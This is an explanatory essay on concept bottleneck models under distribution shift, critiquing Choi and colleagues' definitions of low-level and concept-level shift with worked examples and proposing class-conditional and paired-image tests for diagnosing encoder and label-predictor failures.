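# Low-Level and Concept-Level Distribution Shift in Concept-Based Models

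## Concept-based models and distribution shift

A concept-based model is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of concepts that people can name, such as "webbed feet" or "water background" for a photograph of a bird, and then computes a label, such as "waterbird", from those scores. In the standard form, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), the label depends on the input only through these scores, which form the bottleneck. Researchers built such classifiers for faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea by showing that a modern network with a bottleneck could be nearly as accurate as one without.

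Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives after deployment. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) divides the shifts that can affect a concept bottleneck model (CBM) into two types. Low-level shifts, such as noise and blur, should leave the distribution of concept scores unchanged, while concept-level shifts, such as a swapped background, change it.

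### The parts of a concept bottleneck model

Recent CBMs start from a backbone, a large pretrained network written φ, which turns an input x into a list of d numbers, the features φ(x). A typical backbone is the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The version that Choi and colleagues used for most of their experiments produces 768 features per image. A concept layer h turns the features into m concept scores, and a label predictor g turns the scores into one number per class, the logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Backbone and concept layer together make up the concept encoder. In the linear form that Choi and colleagues adopt, both steps after the backbone are matrix products:

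v = Cφ(x)

logits = Wv + b

Each row of C is a unit vector in the feature space that represents one concept, so a concept score measures how far the features extend in that direction. W contains one weight for each class-concept pair, and b contains one constant for each class.

Suppose a model separates waterbirds from landbirds with two concepts, "webbed feet" and "water background". Their weights are 2 and 1 for waterbird and −2 and −1 for landbird, and the bias b is zero. A duck on a pond scores 0.8 for webbed feet and 0.6 for water background. Its waterbird logit is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 and its landbird logit is −2.2, and a user can see that the feet contributed 1.6 to the waterbird logit and the pond 0.6. If the same duck were on a lawn, the background score might drop to −0.6. The waterbird logit would then be 1.0, and the model would still predict "waterbird". If the background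 weights were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the waterbird logit would be −0.2 and the model would predict "landbird".

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder and the label predictor. An independent bottleneck trains them separately, fitting the predictor to the true concepts. A sequential bottleneck fits the encoder first, then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores. A joint bottleneck fits both at once, minimising the error on labels plus λ times the error on concepts. On a task with 200 bird species, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, the other two about 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On grading arthritis in knee x-rays, all three bottlenecks had a slightly lower average error than the ordinary network.

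### Where the concepts come from

A CBM needs a concept vocabulary and a way to link each concept to the features. Koh and colleagues took both from human annotators. The bird photographs came with values for 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For the knee X-rays, radiologists had assessed ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. This approach requires the most labelling, but its scores are the easiest to interpret because each has a name and a true value to check it against. Those true values can still be approximate. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is treated as having them.

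*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) takes concept annotations from a separate concept bank instead of the training set. The bank has 50 pairs of images per concept, and in each pair one image shows the concept, such as stripes, and the other doesn't. A linear support vector machine separates the features of the two groups, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary becomes that concept's row of C. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other methods, such as taking the difference between the two groups' average features. The backbone stays frozen, and only the label predictor needs training on the task. On the bird data, an original CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy. In the post-hoc model, however, a concept's name is a less reliable guide to what its vector represents, because the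 vector captures whatever happened to distinguish the example images.

CLIP can also remove the need for the bank. Its text encoder shares a feature space with its image encoder, so the features of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. This requires no image labels, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma.

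Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the language model GPT-3 to generate the concept vocabulary. They prompted it for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. The prompt about surroundings deliberately brought backgrounds into the vocabulary, but they omitted it for the bird data. They then removed long phrases, near-copies of the class names, near-duplicates, and concepts barely present in the training images. They used CLIP to score every training image against each remaining concept, trained the concept layer so that its scores tracked CLIP's, and dropped the concepts whose scores tracked poorly. The label predictor was sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so that a person could read the reasons for a prediction. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark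 with 1,000 classes, the method produced 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, against 76% for the original network.

No person labels a concept anywhere in this procedure, which means that CLIP's errors pass into the scores. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) notes that CLIP's annotations can be unreliable for individual images, and that label-free CBMs still predict less well than standard image models. The price in accuracy is visible on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues used the same CLIP backbone:

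| Model | Concepts (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | none | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM, concept bank | 170 / 170 | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CLIP text | 206 / 527 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 128 / 824 | 86.4% | 65.1% |

A concept vocabulary can also be learned without labels. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) treat the concept vectors as parameters and adjust them until the concept scores alone recover as much as possible of a trained network's accuracy. Their completeness score is the best accuracy attainable from the concept scores minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the network's own accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. An extra term in the training objective pulls each vector towards the image patches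 nearest to it and pushes the vectors apart. This is meant to make each vector stand for one recognisable thing. The learned concepts are harder to interpret because they have no names, so somebody has to look at the nearest patches and work out what each concept is.

Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on a post-hoc CBM, a label-free CBM and a CBM with learned concepts, none of which requires concept annotations on the task's own images. Without such annotations, nobody can check directly whether a changed score is wrong or correctly reflects a change in the image. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) train on annotated concepts in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, and they say that being able to check this is an advantage over post-hoc CBMs and over Choi and colleagues' method.

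### Interventions and baselines

A concept intervention replaces a model's concept score with the true value at test time and recomputes the label. Suppose the encoder misses the feet of the duck on the pond and scores them −0.8. This makes the waterbird logit −1.0, so the prediction is wrong. A user who can see the feet sets the score back to 0.8, and the logit returns to 2.2. When Koh and colleagues simulated such a user with the dataset's annotations, correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The size of the gain depends on the training. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent bottleneck did best because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. Correcting the concepts made a joint model slightly worse when its training had put too little weight on the concept loss.

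An intervention corrects only one prediction. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that a model that relies on the wrong concepts will repeat the same error on new inputs. Changing W, for example by setting the weight of "water background" to zero, alters every prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a global edit.

To measure what the concepts contribute, researchers compare a CBM with classifiers that use the same backbone but no concepts, usually a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on φ(x). (Koh and colleagues also use "linear probe" for a classifier that predicts a concept, rather than the label, from a network's hidden layers.) Combining the CBM's two equations gives logits = WCφ(x) + b, which is also a linear function of the features but must factor through the concepts. A linear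 probe can therefore represent anything a linear CBM can, so if the CBM does better, the cause must be the training or some departure from the linear form. Choi and colleagues found such a gap on CIFAR-100 before any shift, where their CBM with learned concepts reached 83.9% and the linear probe 66.7%. The bottleneck is also not always narrow. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 features, so in principle only the sparsity of W limits which linear functions it can express.

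Zero-shot prediction needs no training on the task. CLIP converts one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a landbird", into text features and predicts the class whose text features are closest to the image features. A zero-shot classifier cannot learn a spurious correlation from the training set, such as waterbirds always appearing on water, because it never uses that set. However, it is usually less accurate than a trained classifier before the shift. On Waterbirds, a benchmark with this spurious correlation, Choi and colleagues measured 82.6% accuracy for zero-shot prediction and 97.4% for the linear probe on images like those in training.

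### Source domain, target domain and the standard kinds of shift

The source domain is the data a model learns from, and the target domain is the data it is used on after deployment. In Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue slides, the source slides come from three hospitals and the target slides come from another with its own staining and equipment. Choi and colleagues assume that the target inputs have no labels, as would usually be the case in a working hospital.

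Each domain is a probability distribution over inputs, and a concept encoder converts it into a distribution over concept scores. If we repeatedly draw an image at random from the domain and compute its m scores, the relative frequencies of the score vectors approach this concept-score distribution, which is called the push-forward of the image distribution under the encoder. If half of the images show water, about half of the vectors will have a high score for "water background", provided that the encoder recognises water. The concept-score distribution therefore depends on the encoder as well as on the images. Running the score vectors through the label predictor gives a distribution of predictions.

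Machine learning has an older vocabulary for shifts, which makes no mention of concept scores and looks only at inputs x and labels y. Their joint distribution splits in two ways, into p(x)p(y|x) or into p(y)p(x|y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor and keeps the other, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out:

- Covariate shift changes p(x) and keeps p(y|x). In the example of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a classifier trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then meets cartoons of them.
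- Label shift changes p(y) and keeps p(x|y). A disease becomes more common, while the patients who have it look the same as before.
- Concept shift changes p(y|x), the way labels depend on inputs. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, found that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived.

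Concept shift, also called concept drift (for instance in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, 2025), is different from concept-level shift. In concept shift, the "concept" is what the label stands for, and its relation to the inputs changes. In concept-level shift, the concepts are the intermediate ones that a CBM scores, and the correct label for a given image stays the same. For example, a duck is a waterbird whether it is on a lawn or a pond. In the older terminology, swapped backgrounds and added noise are therefore both covariate shifts, and Koh and colleagues describe their experiment with changed backgrounds as a covariate shift. The distinction between low-level and concept-level shifts is mostly a distinction within covariate shift.

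In research on out-of-distribution detection, "semantic shift" usually means the appearance of classes that were absent from training, as in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead uses the term for a change in the relation between input and target, which is closer to concept shift.

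### The expectation that concepts make a model robust

Much of what a photograph contains, such as sensor noise, lighting and compression artifacts, has no bearing on its label. In principle, a CBM discards all of this, because anything that leaves the concept scores unchanged cannot affect the prediction. Koh and colleagues had a further reason to expect robustness against misleading backgrounds. Many species share each attribute, so even if every species has its own background in training, an attribute such as black wings appears against many backgrounds, and the encoder is less likely to rely on the background to predict it. They tested this on bird photographs whose backgrounds they had replaced, assigning each species a background for training and reassigning the backgrounds for the test. The joint bottleneck misclassified 48% of the test images, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.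 They also warned that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust. The 112 attributes they used all describe the bird.

According to Choi and colleagues, a central premise of CBMs is that passing predictions through concepts should, in theory, make them "more invariant to inconsequential input changes". In their experiments, however, CBMs were often no more robust than classifiers without concepts on the same backbone.

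## The two definitions and what they leave out

Choi and colleagues wanted to know which part of a CBM fails when its accuracy drops after deployment. They formally defined the two kinds of shift by comparing concept scores and predictions in the source domain with those in the target domain, then derived three possible failures.

### Shifts as transformations of the input

The definitions start from a finite set of transformations, T = {t₀, t₁, …, tₖ}, each of which turns an input into another input. The first, t₀, changes nothing. Of the others, one might blur a photograph and another might replace the water behind a bird with land. Each domain has its own probabilities for the transformations, μ_s in the source domain and μ_t in the target domain. In the source domain t₀ has probability 1, so every image stays as it is. In the target domain at least one of the other transformations has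 a probability above zero. The joint distribution of images and labels in the target domain is then

P_t(x, y) = Σᵢ μ_t(tᵢ) P(tᵢ⁻¹(x), y)

where P is the source distribution and tᵢ⁻¹(x) is the image that tᵢ turns into x. To produce a target image, one draws a labelled image from the source domain, draws a transformation, applies it and keeps the label. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025), in *CONDA*, the published version of the same work, still mention T and μ_t but no longer define them.

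Each image keeps its label, and the choice of transformation doesn't depend on that label, so every class is as common in the target domain as in the source domain, and no new class can appear. The definitions therefore don't cover label shift. The formula fits CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. It fits Camelyon17 less well because the target slides show different tissue from the source slides, so applying it means imagining each target slide as a source slide that somebody stained and scanned again.

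### Low-level and concept-level shift

P_con(D) stands for the concept-score distribution of a domain D, and P_pred(D) for the resulting distribution of predictions. With D_s for the source domain and D_t for the target domain, the definitions are:

- **Low-level shift:** P_con(D_t) = P_con(D_s).
- **Concept-level shift:** P_con(D_t) ≠ P_con(D_s), but P_pred(D_t) = P_pred(D_s).

A low-level shift doesn't change the distribution of concept scores, so it doesn't change the distribution of predictions either, because the label predictor receives only the scores. But predictions can also stay the same when the scores change. If "water background" has a weight of zero, a model makes the same predictions for ducks on ponds and ducks on lawns, although their background scores differ.

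Strictly speaking, P_pred is a distribution of logits, because Choi and colleagues define g as a function from scores to logits. This makes the condition for a concept-level shift very hard to meet. When the duck from the earlier example moves from the pond to the lawn, its waterbird logit falls from 2.2 to 1.0, but the model still predicts "waterbird". A domain full of such ducks would change the distribution of logits without changing the distribution of predicted classes. It seems more sensible to read P_pred as the distribution of predicted classes, because otherwise a swapped background would rarely count as a concept-level shift for any model that gives the background some weight.

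### Three failure modes

From these definitions Choi and colleagues derive three ways in which a CBM can fail:

- **Encoder failure.** P_con changes under a low-level shift. For example, noise lowers the score for "webbed feet" even though the feet are still visible. The predictions may then change as well.
- **Label-predictor failure.** Under a concept-level shift the scores change, and the label predictor turns the new scores into different predictions. This happened to the duck on the lawn when the background weights were 3 and −3. On their conference poster for *CONDA*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues describe this failure as "Concept reliance is not adapted".
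- **Incomplete concept set.** No label predictor of the permitted type, such as a linear one, gives the same P_pred in both domains, because the concept vocabulary lacks information that the task requires.

An encoder failure calls for new concept vectors (the matrix C), a label-predictor failure calls for new weights (W and b), and an incomplete concept set calls for additional concepts.

### Model scores and true concepts

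Taken literally, the definitions make an encoder failure impossible. A low-level shift leaves P_con, the distribution of the scores the model produces, unchanged. If noise changes those scores, it is not a low-level shift for that model, so the model cannot have failed under a low-level shift. The definitions also rule out a label-predictor failure, because a concept-level shift leaves P_pred unchanged and the failure is a change in P_pred. A shift that changes both distributions is neither kind, yet either failure can change both. Comparing the two distributions therefore cannot show whether the encoder or the label predictor is at fault.

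This objection is an inference from the equations, and Choi and colleagues' wording suggests an answer to it. They describe an encoder failure as "violating the requirement for a low-level shift". On that reading, the equation is a standard that a good encoder should meet on noisy images, and noise must be shown to be a low-level shift in some other way. In their experiments, they classify each shift by its dataset. They treat CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as low-level shifts, and Waterbirds and Metashift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose surroundings change, as concept-level shifts. They put Camelyon17 in a separate category, "natural shift", but later write that it resembles a low-level shift because lighting differs between hospitals.

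The definitions work if the true concepts determine the kind of shift and the model's scores determine whether the model has failed. Let c*(x) be the true concepts of an image x, meaning the answers that a competent annotator would give for every concept in the vocabulary. The two kinds of shift then become:

- A low-level shift leaves the true concepts of every image as they were: c*(t(x)) = c*(x).
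- A concept-level shift changes the true concepts of some images but not their correct labels.

Neither definition mentions a model, so mild noise is a low-level shift whichever model receives it. An encoder fails if its scores do not follow the true concepts. A label predictor fails if it computes the wrong labels from correct scores when another label predictor could have computed the right ones.

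*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also separates true concepts from scores. It distinguishes a ground-truth function, which assigns concepts to images, from the concept projection that a model learns. Its analysis assumes that the probability of a concept given an image is the same in both domains. The revised definitions need this assumption too, because if "water background" included wet sand in one photographer's data but not in another's, c* would not be a single function.

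Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, define shifts without reference to any model. They describe each image by a set of attributes, such as the shape of an object or the hospital that produced a slide, and treat the label as one of these attributes. They split the joint distribution into p(attributes) × p(image | attributes). A shift changes how often the attributes occur and in which combinations, while p(image | attributes) stays the same. This framework does not separate low-level from concept-level shifts, because it treats both a hospital's staining and an object's colour as attributes.

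The revised definitions are harder to apply than Choi and colleagues' equations. P_con can be estimated from unlabelled images, but c* requires an annotator. In a CBM with learned concepts, an unnamed concept also has no true value to compare its score with.

### Four cases

Comparing the true concepts with the scores gives four cases. The examples use the duck on the pond, which scores 0.8 for "webbed feet" and 0.6 for "water background".

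| True concepts | Concept scores | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Low-level shift, robust encoder | After slight blur, "webbed feet" still scores 0.8 |
| Unchanged | Changed | Low-level shift, encoder failure | After noise, the feet are still visible but score −0.8 |
| Changed | Changed | Concept-level shift that the encoder registers; the label predictor may or may not fail | A lawn replaces the pond, and "water background" falls to −0.6 |
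| Changed | Unchanged | Concept-level shift that the encoder misses | A lawn replaces the pond, and "water background" still scores 0.6 |

The comparison works best concept by concept, because one shift can affect several concepts differently. Replacing the pond might correctly lower the score for "water background" but also wrongly lower the score for "webbed feet". A shift can also wrongly raise a score. He et al. (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, attribute a CBM's failures on medical images from outside its training domain to some concepts that would help identify the class but score too low, and to some confusing concepts that score high when they should not. Their repair amplifies the helpful concepts and masks the confusing ones.

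Choi and colleagues' list omits concept-level shifts that the encoder misses. Their equations classify such a shift as low-level, with no failure, because P_con is the same in both domains. This problem differs from an incomplete concept set because the concept is in the vocabulary, but its score does not change when the concept does. For example, if every waterbird in the training data stood on water, the encoder could learn to score "water background" from the bird's body. The score would then stay at 0.6 when a lawn replaced the pond.

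A concept-level shift leaves the correct label the same, and if every score also stays the same, so does the prediction. A change that the encoder misses completely therefore does not affect accuracy. It does harm the explanation, which still includes water that is no longer there, and any concept intervention based on that explanation. Suppose the weights for "webbed feet" and "water background" are 2 and 3. With the unchanged background score, the waterbird logit is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the model correctly predicts "waterbird". If a user notices the lawn and corrects the background score to −0.6, the logit falls to −0.2 and the prediction becomes wrong.

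Equal scores are therefore not always desirable, because an accurate encoder must produce different scores when the true concepts differ between domains. In their training method, Xu and colleagues align the concept representations of the two domains but allow small differences, since forcing the distributions to be equal can hurt performance.

### Equal distributions, opposite predictions

Another weakness of Choi and colleagues' definitions is that they compare the two domains as wholes, and the domains can have the same distribution of scores even when the scores belong to different images. This would be a problem even if P_con were a distribution of true concepts.

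Consider a model with a single concept, "water background", which it always scores correctly, giving 0.6 for water and −0.6 for land. Half of the birds are waterbirds and half are landbirds. In the source domain, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the label predictor learns to predict "waterbird" whenever the score is positive. In the target domain, every waterbird is on land and every landbird is on water.

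| | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every waterbird | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Score of every landbird | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| P_con | half 0.6, half −0.6 | half 0.6, half −0.6 |
| P_pred | half "waterbird", half "landbird" | half "waterbird", half "landbird" |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

P_con, P_pred and the distribution of the logits are unchanged, but every prediction is now wrong. Under the equations, this counts as a low-level shift that the model has handled well, even though Choi and colleagues give swapped backgrounds as an example of a concept-level shift. The revised definition avoids this mistake because it compares c*(t(x)) with c*(x) for each image, and every image's background has changed.

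The two distributions match exactly only because the classes are equally common. If 55% of the birds were waterbirds, the share of positive scores would fall from 55% to 45%. A large enough sample would reveal that difference, but it would look small compared with a fall in accuracy from 100% to 0%.

Retraining the label predictor would not produce a model that works in both domains. A positive score means "waterbird" in one domain and "landbird" in the other, so whichever label the predictor assigns to it is correct in only one of them. The problem is that the concept set contains nothing about the bird, even though it meets the formal condition for completeness, equal P_pred.

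The example is simplified, but it resembles one of Choi and colleagues' experiments. Their version of Waterbirds reverses the background of every class in the target domain, and the concept bank for their post-hoc CBM contained no concepts related to birds. The CBM's accuracy in the target domain was 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Other benchmarks contain similar reversals. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of face photographs in which the correlation between gender and age in the training data is reversed in the test data.

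This can happen without a correlation reversing. In another example from Jeon and colleagues, the source domain has only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the target domain has every combination of shape and colour equally often. Suppose a CBM predicts shape from colour scores alone. If the three kinds of object are equally common in the source domain, each colour makes up a third of the images in both domains, so P_con and P_pred stay the same, but accuracy falls from 100% to about 33%. Wiles and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of a label and one other attribute. Some shifts change how often the attribute's values occur, while a broken spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute). If a vocabulary covers only that attribute, its score distribution cannot reveal a change in p(label | attribute).

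### The same problem in domain adaptation

Applying this objection to Choi and colleagues' definitions is an inference, but the underlying problem is well known in domain adaptation, the field that adapts models trained in one domain (the source) to work in another (the target). Many of its methods train a network to produce features with the same distribution in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that matching the distributions does not guarantee accuracy in the target domain, even when the model is accurate in the source domain.

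Their counterexample uses a single number, x, as input. In the source domain, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belongs to class 1 if it is above −1/2. In the target domain, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belongs to class 1 if it is below 3/2. A classifier that assigns class 1 to every number between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. A feature map then adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. The features in both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions are identical. But class 1 is the upper half of the interval in the source domain and the lower half in the target domain. Every classifier that uses only the feature therefore classifies each value correctly in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1.

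The feature map here plays the same role as the encoder that scores only the background. It discards information in the original input that is sufficient to classify correctly in both domains. *DIRL* (2020), a method for transferring robot policies from simulation to the real world, calls this pattern "cross label matching". Zhao and colleagues also give a simpler example, a map that sends every input to the same value, which makes the feature distributions equal under any shift. Similarly, a concept encoder that gave all images the same scores would turn every shift into a low-level one, although the problem would show up as poor accuracy in the source domain.

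Zhao and colleagues trace their counterexample to conditional shift, which *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) defines as a change in p(x|y) while p(y) stays the same. For instance, the class "car" might consist mostly of sedans in training and of trucks at test time. In the bird example, the scores undergo a conditional shift because each class is as common as before but has the opposite score. They also undergo a concept shift in the older sense, since p(score) stays the same while p(label | score) reverses. The images themselves undergo only a covariate shift, but the encoder turns it into a concept shift in the scores by discarding the bird.

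### Comparing scores within each class

A better test compares the class-conditional distributions, that is, the distribution of scores among the waterbirds and, separately, among the landbirds. In the example with swapped backgrounds it immediately shows the change, because the waterbirds' scores go from always 0.6 to always −0.6. The reason it works is visible in the formula for accuracy:

accuracy = Σ_y P(y) × P(g predicts y | true class is y)

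For a fixed label predictor, the second factor depends only on how the scores are distributed within class y. If that distribution is the same in both domains for every class, so is the accuracy on each class. If the classes are also equally common in both domains, the overall accuracy is unchanged. Equality of P_con does not guarantee this. *Co-regularized Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) similarly notes that, once the overall feature distributions match, a classifier can have a low error in both domains only if the class-conditional distributions match as well.

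Choi and colleagues use this criterion in their repair for encoder failures, although it is stricter than their definition of the failure. They adjust the concept vectors until the scores within each class resemble those in the source domain, assuming that the classes remain about equally common.

The test needs labels in the target domain, but Choi and colleagues assume there are none. They instead use pseudo-labels, which are a model's guesses at the true labels. For each image they take the prediction of the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. They advise against using the CBM's own predictions because the CBM is often not robust to the shift. In the bird example, the CBM would label every bird on water a waterbird, so the scores within that class would be 0.6 in both domains and the comparison would show no change.

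### Comparing paired images

Individual scores can be wrong even when the class-conditional distributions are equal. Suppose that half of the waterbirds in the source domain have visible feet, that the model scores webbed feet correctly, and that the waterbirds' other scores are all alike. If noise made the encoder give high scores for webbed feet to exactly the waterbirds whose feet are hidden, the distribution within the class and the accuracy would stay the same, but every waterbird's score for webbed feet would be wrong.

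Comparing each of the model's scores for an image before and after a change catches this. Under a low-level shift, all the scores should stay about the same. Under a background swap, the score for the background should change, while the scores for the bird and the predicted class should not. The test needs no class labels, and for low-level shifts it needs no concept annotations either, since the true concepts are by definition the same in both images. It detects only errors that the change introduced, because it cannot show that the original scores were right.

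*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) provides the formal basis for such a test. It defines a predictor f as counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z. For example, a model that judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same result for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". For a bird classifier, Z could be the background. The same condition can apply to concept scores, with Z as the noise level and f as the concept encoder.

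Veitch and colleagues also derive what invariance implies for ordinary, unpaired data. The implication depends on whether the input causes the label or the reverse. In bird photographs, the label causes the input, because the species determines what the bird looks like. An invariant predictor's output is then independent of Z within each class, but not necessarily overall. When all the waterbirds are on water, even a classifier that uses only the bird will predict "waterbird" more often for images with water. Comparing predictions across backgrounds without separating the classes would therefore wrongly suggest that this classifier relies on the background.

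Independence within each class is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because a model's outputs can have the same distribution for every value of Z even when changing Z would change the output for individual inputs. Veitch and colleagues add that a dependence on Z can also be hidden when some values of Z are missing from the data. For example, the source domain in Choi and colleagues' version of Waterbirds contains no waterbirds on land, so there is nothing to compare the waterbirds on water with.

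In practice, exact equality is too strict for either test, because even faint noise changes a score slightly and finite samples always differ a little. Each test therefore needs a measure of distance and a threshold. For distributions, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which can be estimated from samples. For paired images, one can compare the average change in a score with the score's usual variation between images.

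Which test is feasible depends on how the target data were obtained. Image corruptions provide pairs automatically because they are applied to existing photographs. Background changes provide them if the researcher can place the same bird in front of both backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues' background-replacement method allows. Camelyon17 has no pairs because its source and target slides show different tissue. The class-conditional comparison is the best test available there, and it requires either true labels for some of the target slides or sufficiently accurate pseudo-labels.

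## Why the list of concepts decides which kind of shift a change is

The revised definitions compare an image's true concepts before and after a change. The true concepts are an annotator's answers for the concepts in the model's vocabulary, so the same change can be a low-level shift for one model and a concept-level shift for another with a different vocabulary. For a model that scores "webbed feet" and "water background", moving the duck from the pond to a lawn is a concept-level shift. If we delete "water background" from the vocabulary, the same move becomes a low-level shift, because the duck still has webbed feet.

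In the original equations, the kind of shift also depends on the list of concepts. Choi and colleagues classify shifts for a given concept layer h, which that list determines. In their experiments, however, they assign each dataset to one kind of shift for all three of their CBMs.

To make the dependence explicit, let c*_V(x) be the true concepts of an image x under a vocabulary V. A transformation t is a low-level shift relative to V if

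c*_V(t(x)) = c*_V(x) for every image x

Adding concepts to a vocabulary V can turn a low-level shift into a concept-level one but never the reverse, because every shift that is low-level relative to the larger vocabulary V′ is also low-level relative to V. Every change is low-level when the vocabulary is empty, but almost none is when it includes a concept for the brightness of each pixel.

### Snow, fog and blur

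The fifteen corruptions in CIFAR10-C include simulated snow, frost and fog and four kinds of blur. Choi and colleagues count all fifteen as low-level, but some models have concepts for weather and blur. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) defined a bank of 170 concepts for natural images, including "snow" and "blurriness". Choi and colleagues built their post-hoc CBM for the CIFAR images from BRODEN, the collection from which Abid and colleagues adapted many of their concepts, so their model may well have scored snow and blurriness too. For a model that does, the snow corruption and the four blurs can all be concept-level shifts, and so can the fog corruption if the model has a concept for fog.

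Abid and colleagues use their concept bank to explain why a model misclassifies an image. Their method searches for a few concepts that would correct the prediction if added to or removed from the image's features. They tested it on models with a known flaw, such as one that had seen dogs only in snow and would misclassify dogs without it. They call the link between dogs and snow a high-level correlation and study low-level image characteristics in a separate experiment, but they explain both kinds of mistake with concepts from the same bank.

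A concept's name does not always determine whether a shift is low-level or concept-level. In the concept bank, "snow" is a setting, like "street", whereas the corruption adds snow to a finished photograph. The shift would be low-level if an annotator takes "snow" to mean snow-covered ground, because the corruption would not change their answer, but concept-level if they take it to mean any visible snow. Similarly, an annotator may not call a photograph blurry if the blur is faint. A vocabulary therefore needs a rule for applying each name.

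How a change is classified determines how the model is repaired. If the snow score rises when snow appears, the encoder is working correctly. Choi and colleagues' repair for encoder failures would still push the score down towards its level in the source domain, where snow was rarer. Accuracy might improve, but the explanation would omit visible snow.

### Colour

Koh and colleagues' bird attributes include wing colour, so a change of hue that turns red wings green is a concept-level shift for their models. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The crowd workers who annotated the photographs disagreed about whether some bellies were red or rufous, a reddish brown, and a slight change of hue could move a belly from one to the other. How to classify a change in lighting depends on what the concept describes. A white wing looks orange at sunset, but an annotator who allows for the light will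 still call it white. The sunset is a low-level shift if the concept is the colour of the wing itself, and a concept-level shift if it is the colour that appears in the photograph.

Researchers often treat colour changes as harmless without checking whether their list of concepts includes colour. Koh and colleagues randomly varied the colours of their training photographs but kept the concept labels, including those for wing colour. This is reasonable if the variations are small. If they were large, the encoder would learn to ignore hue and could not predict the colour concepts. Choi and colleagues give colour jittering, cropping and flipping as examples of low-level shifts, but colour is one of the three categories in their concept bank for Waterbirds, along with nature and textures. Cropping can also affect concepts, since it can remove the bird's feet from the image.

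### Tissue slides from different hospitals

In Camelyon17, a model classifies lymph-node tissue as benign or cancerous. Choi and colleagues compare the change of hospital to a low-level shift because the lighting differs, but the hospitals also stain their slides differently.

The post-hoc CBM for this task uses only colours and textures as concepts. Pathologists stain tissue to make its structures visible in different colours, so a different staining protocol can change which colour concepts are present. If it does, the shift is at least partly concept-level for this model. The label-free CBM uses concepts that GPT-3 suggested. If these describe the shape and arrangement of cells, a change in staining does not affect them and the shift is low-level. The third CBM learns concepts that have no names, so an annotator cannot say whether they have changed.

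Abid and colleagues describe an imaginary pathologist in a similar position. A downloaded model performs poorly on his slides. He finds that their hues differ from those in the training data and corrects the colours before classifying them. Hue is the concept that explains the failure here.

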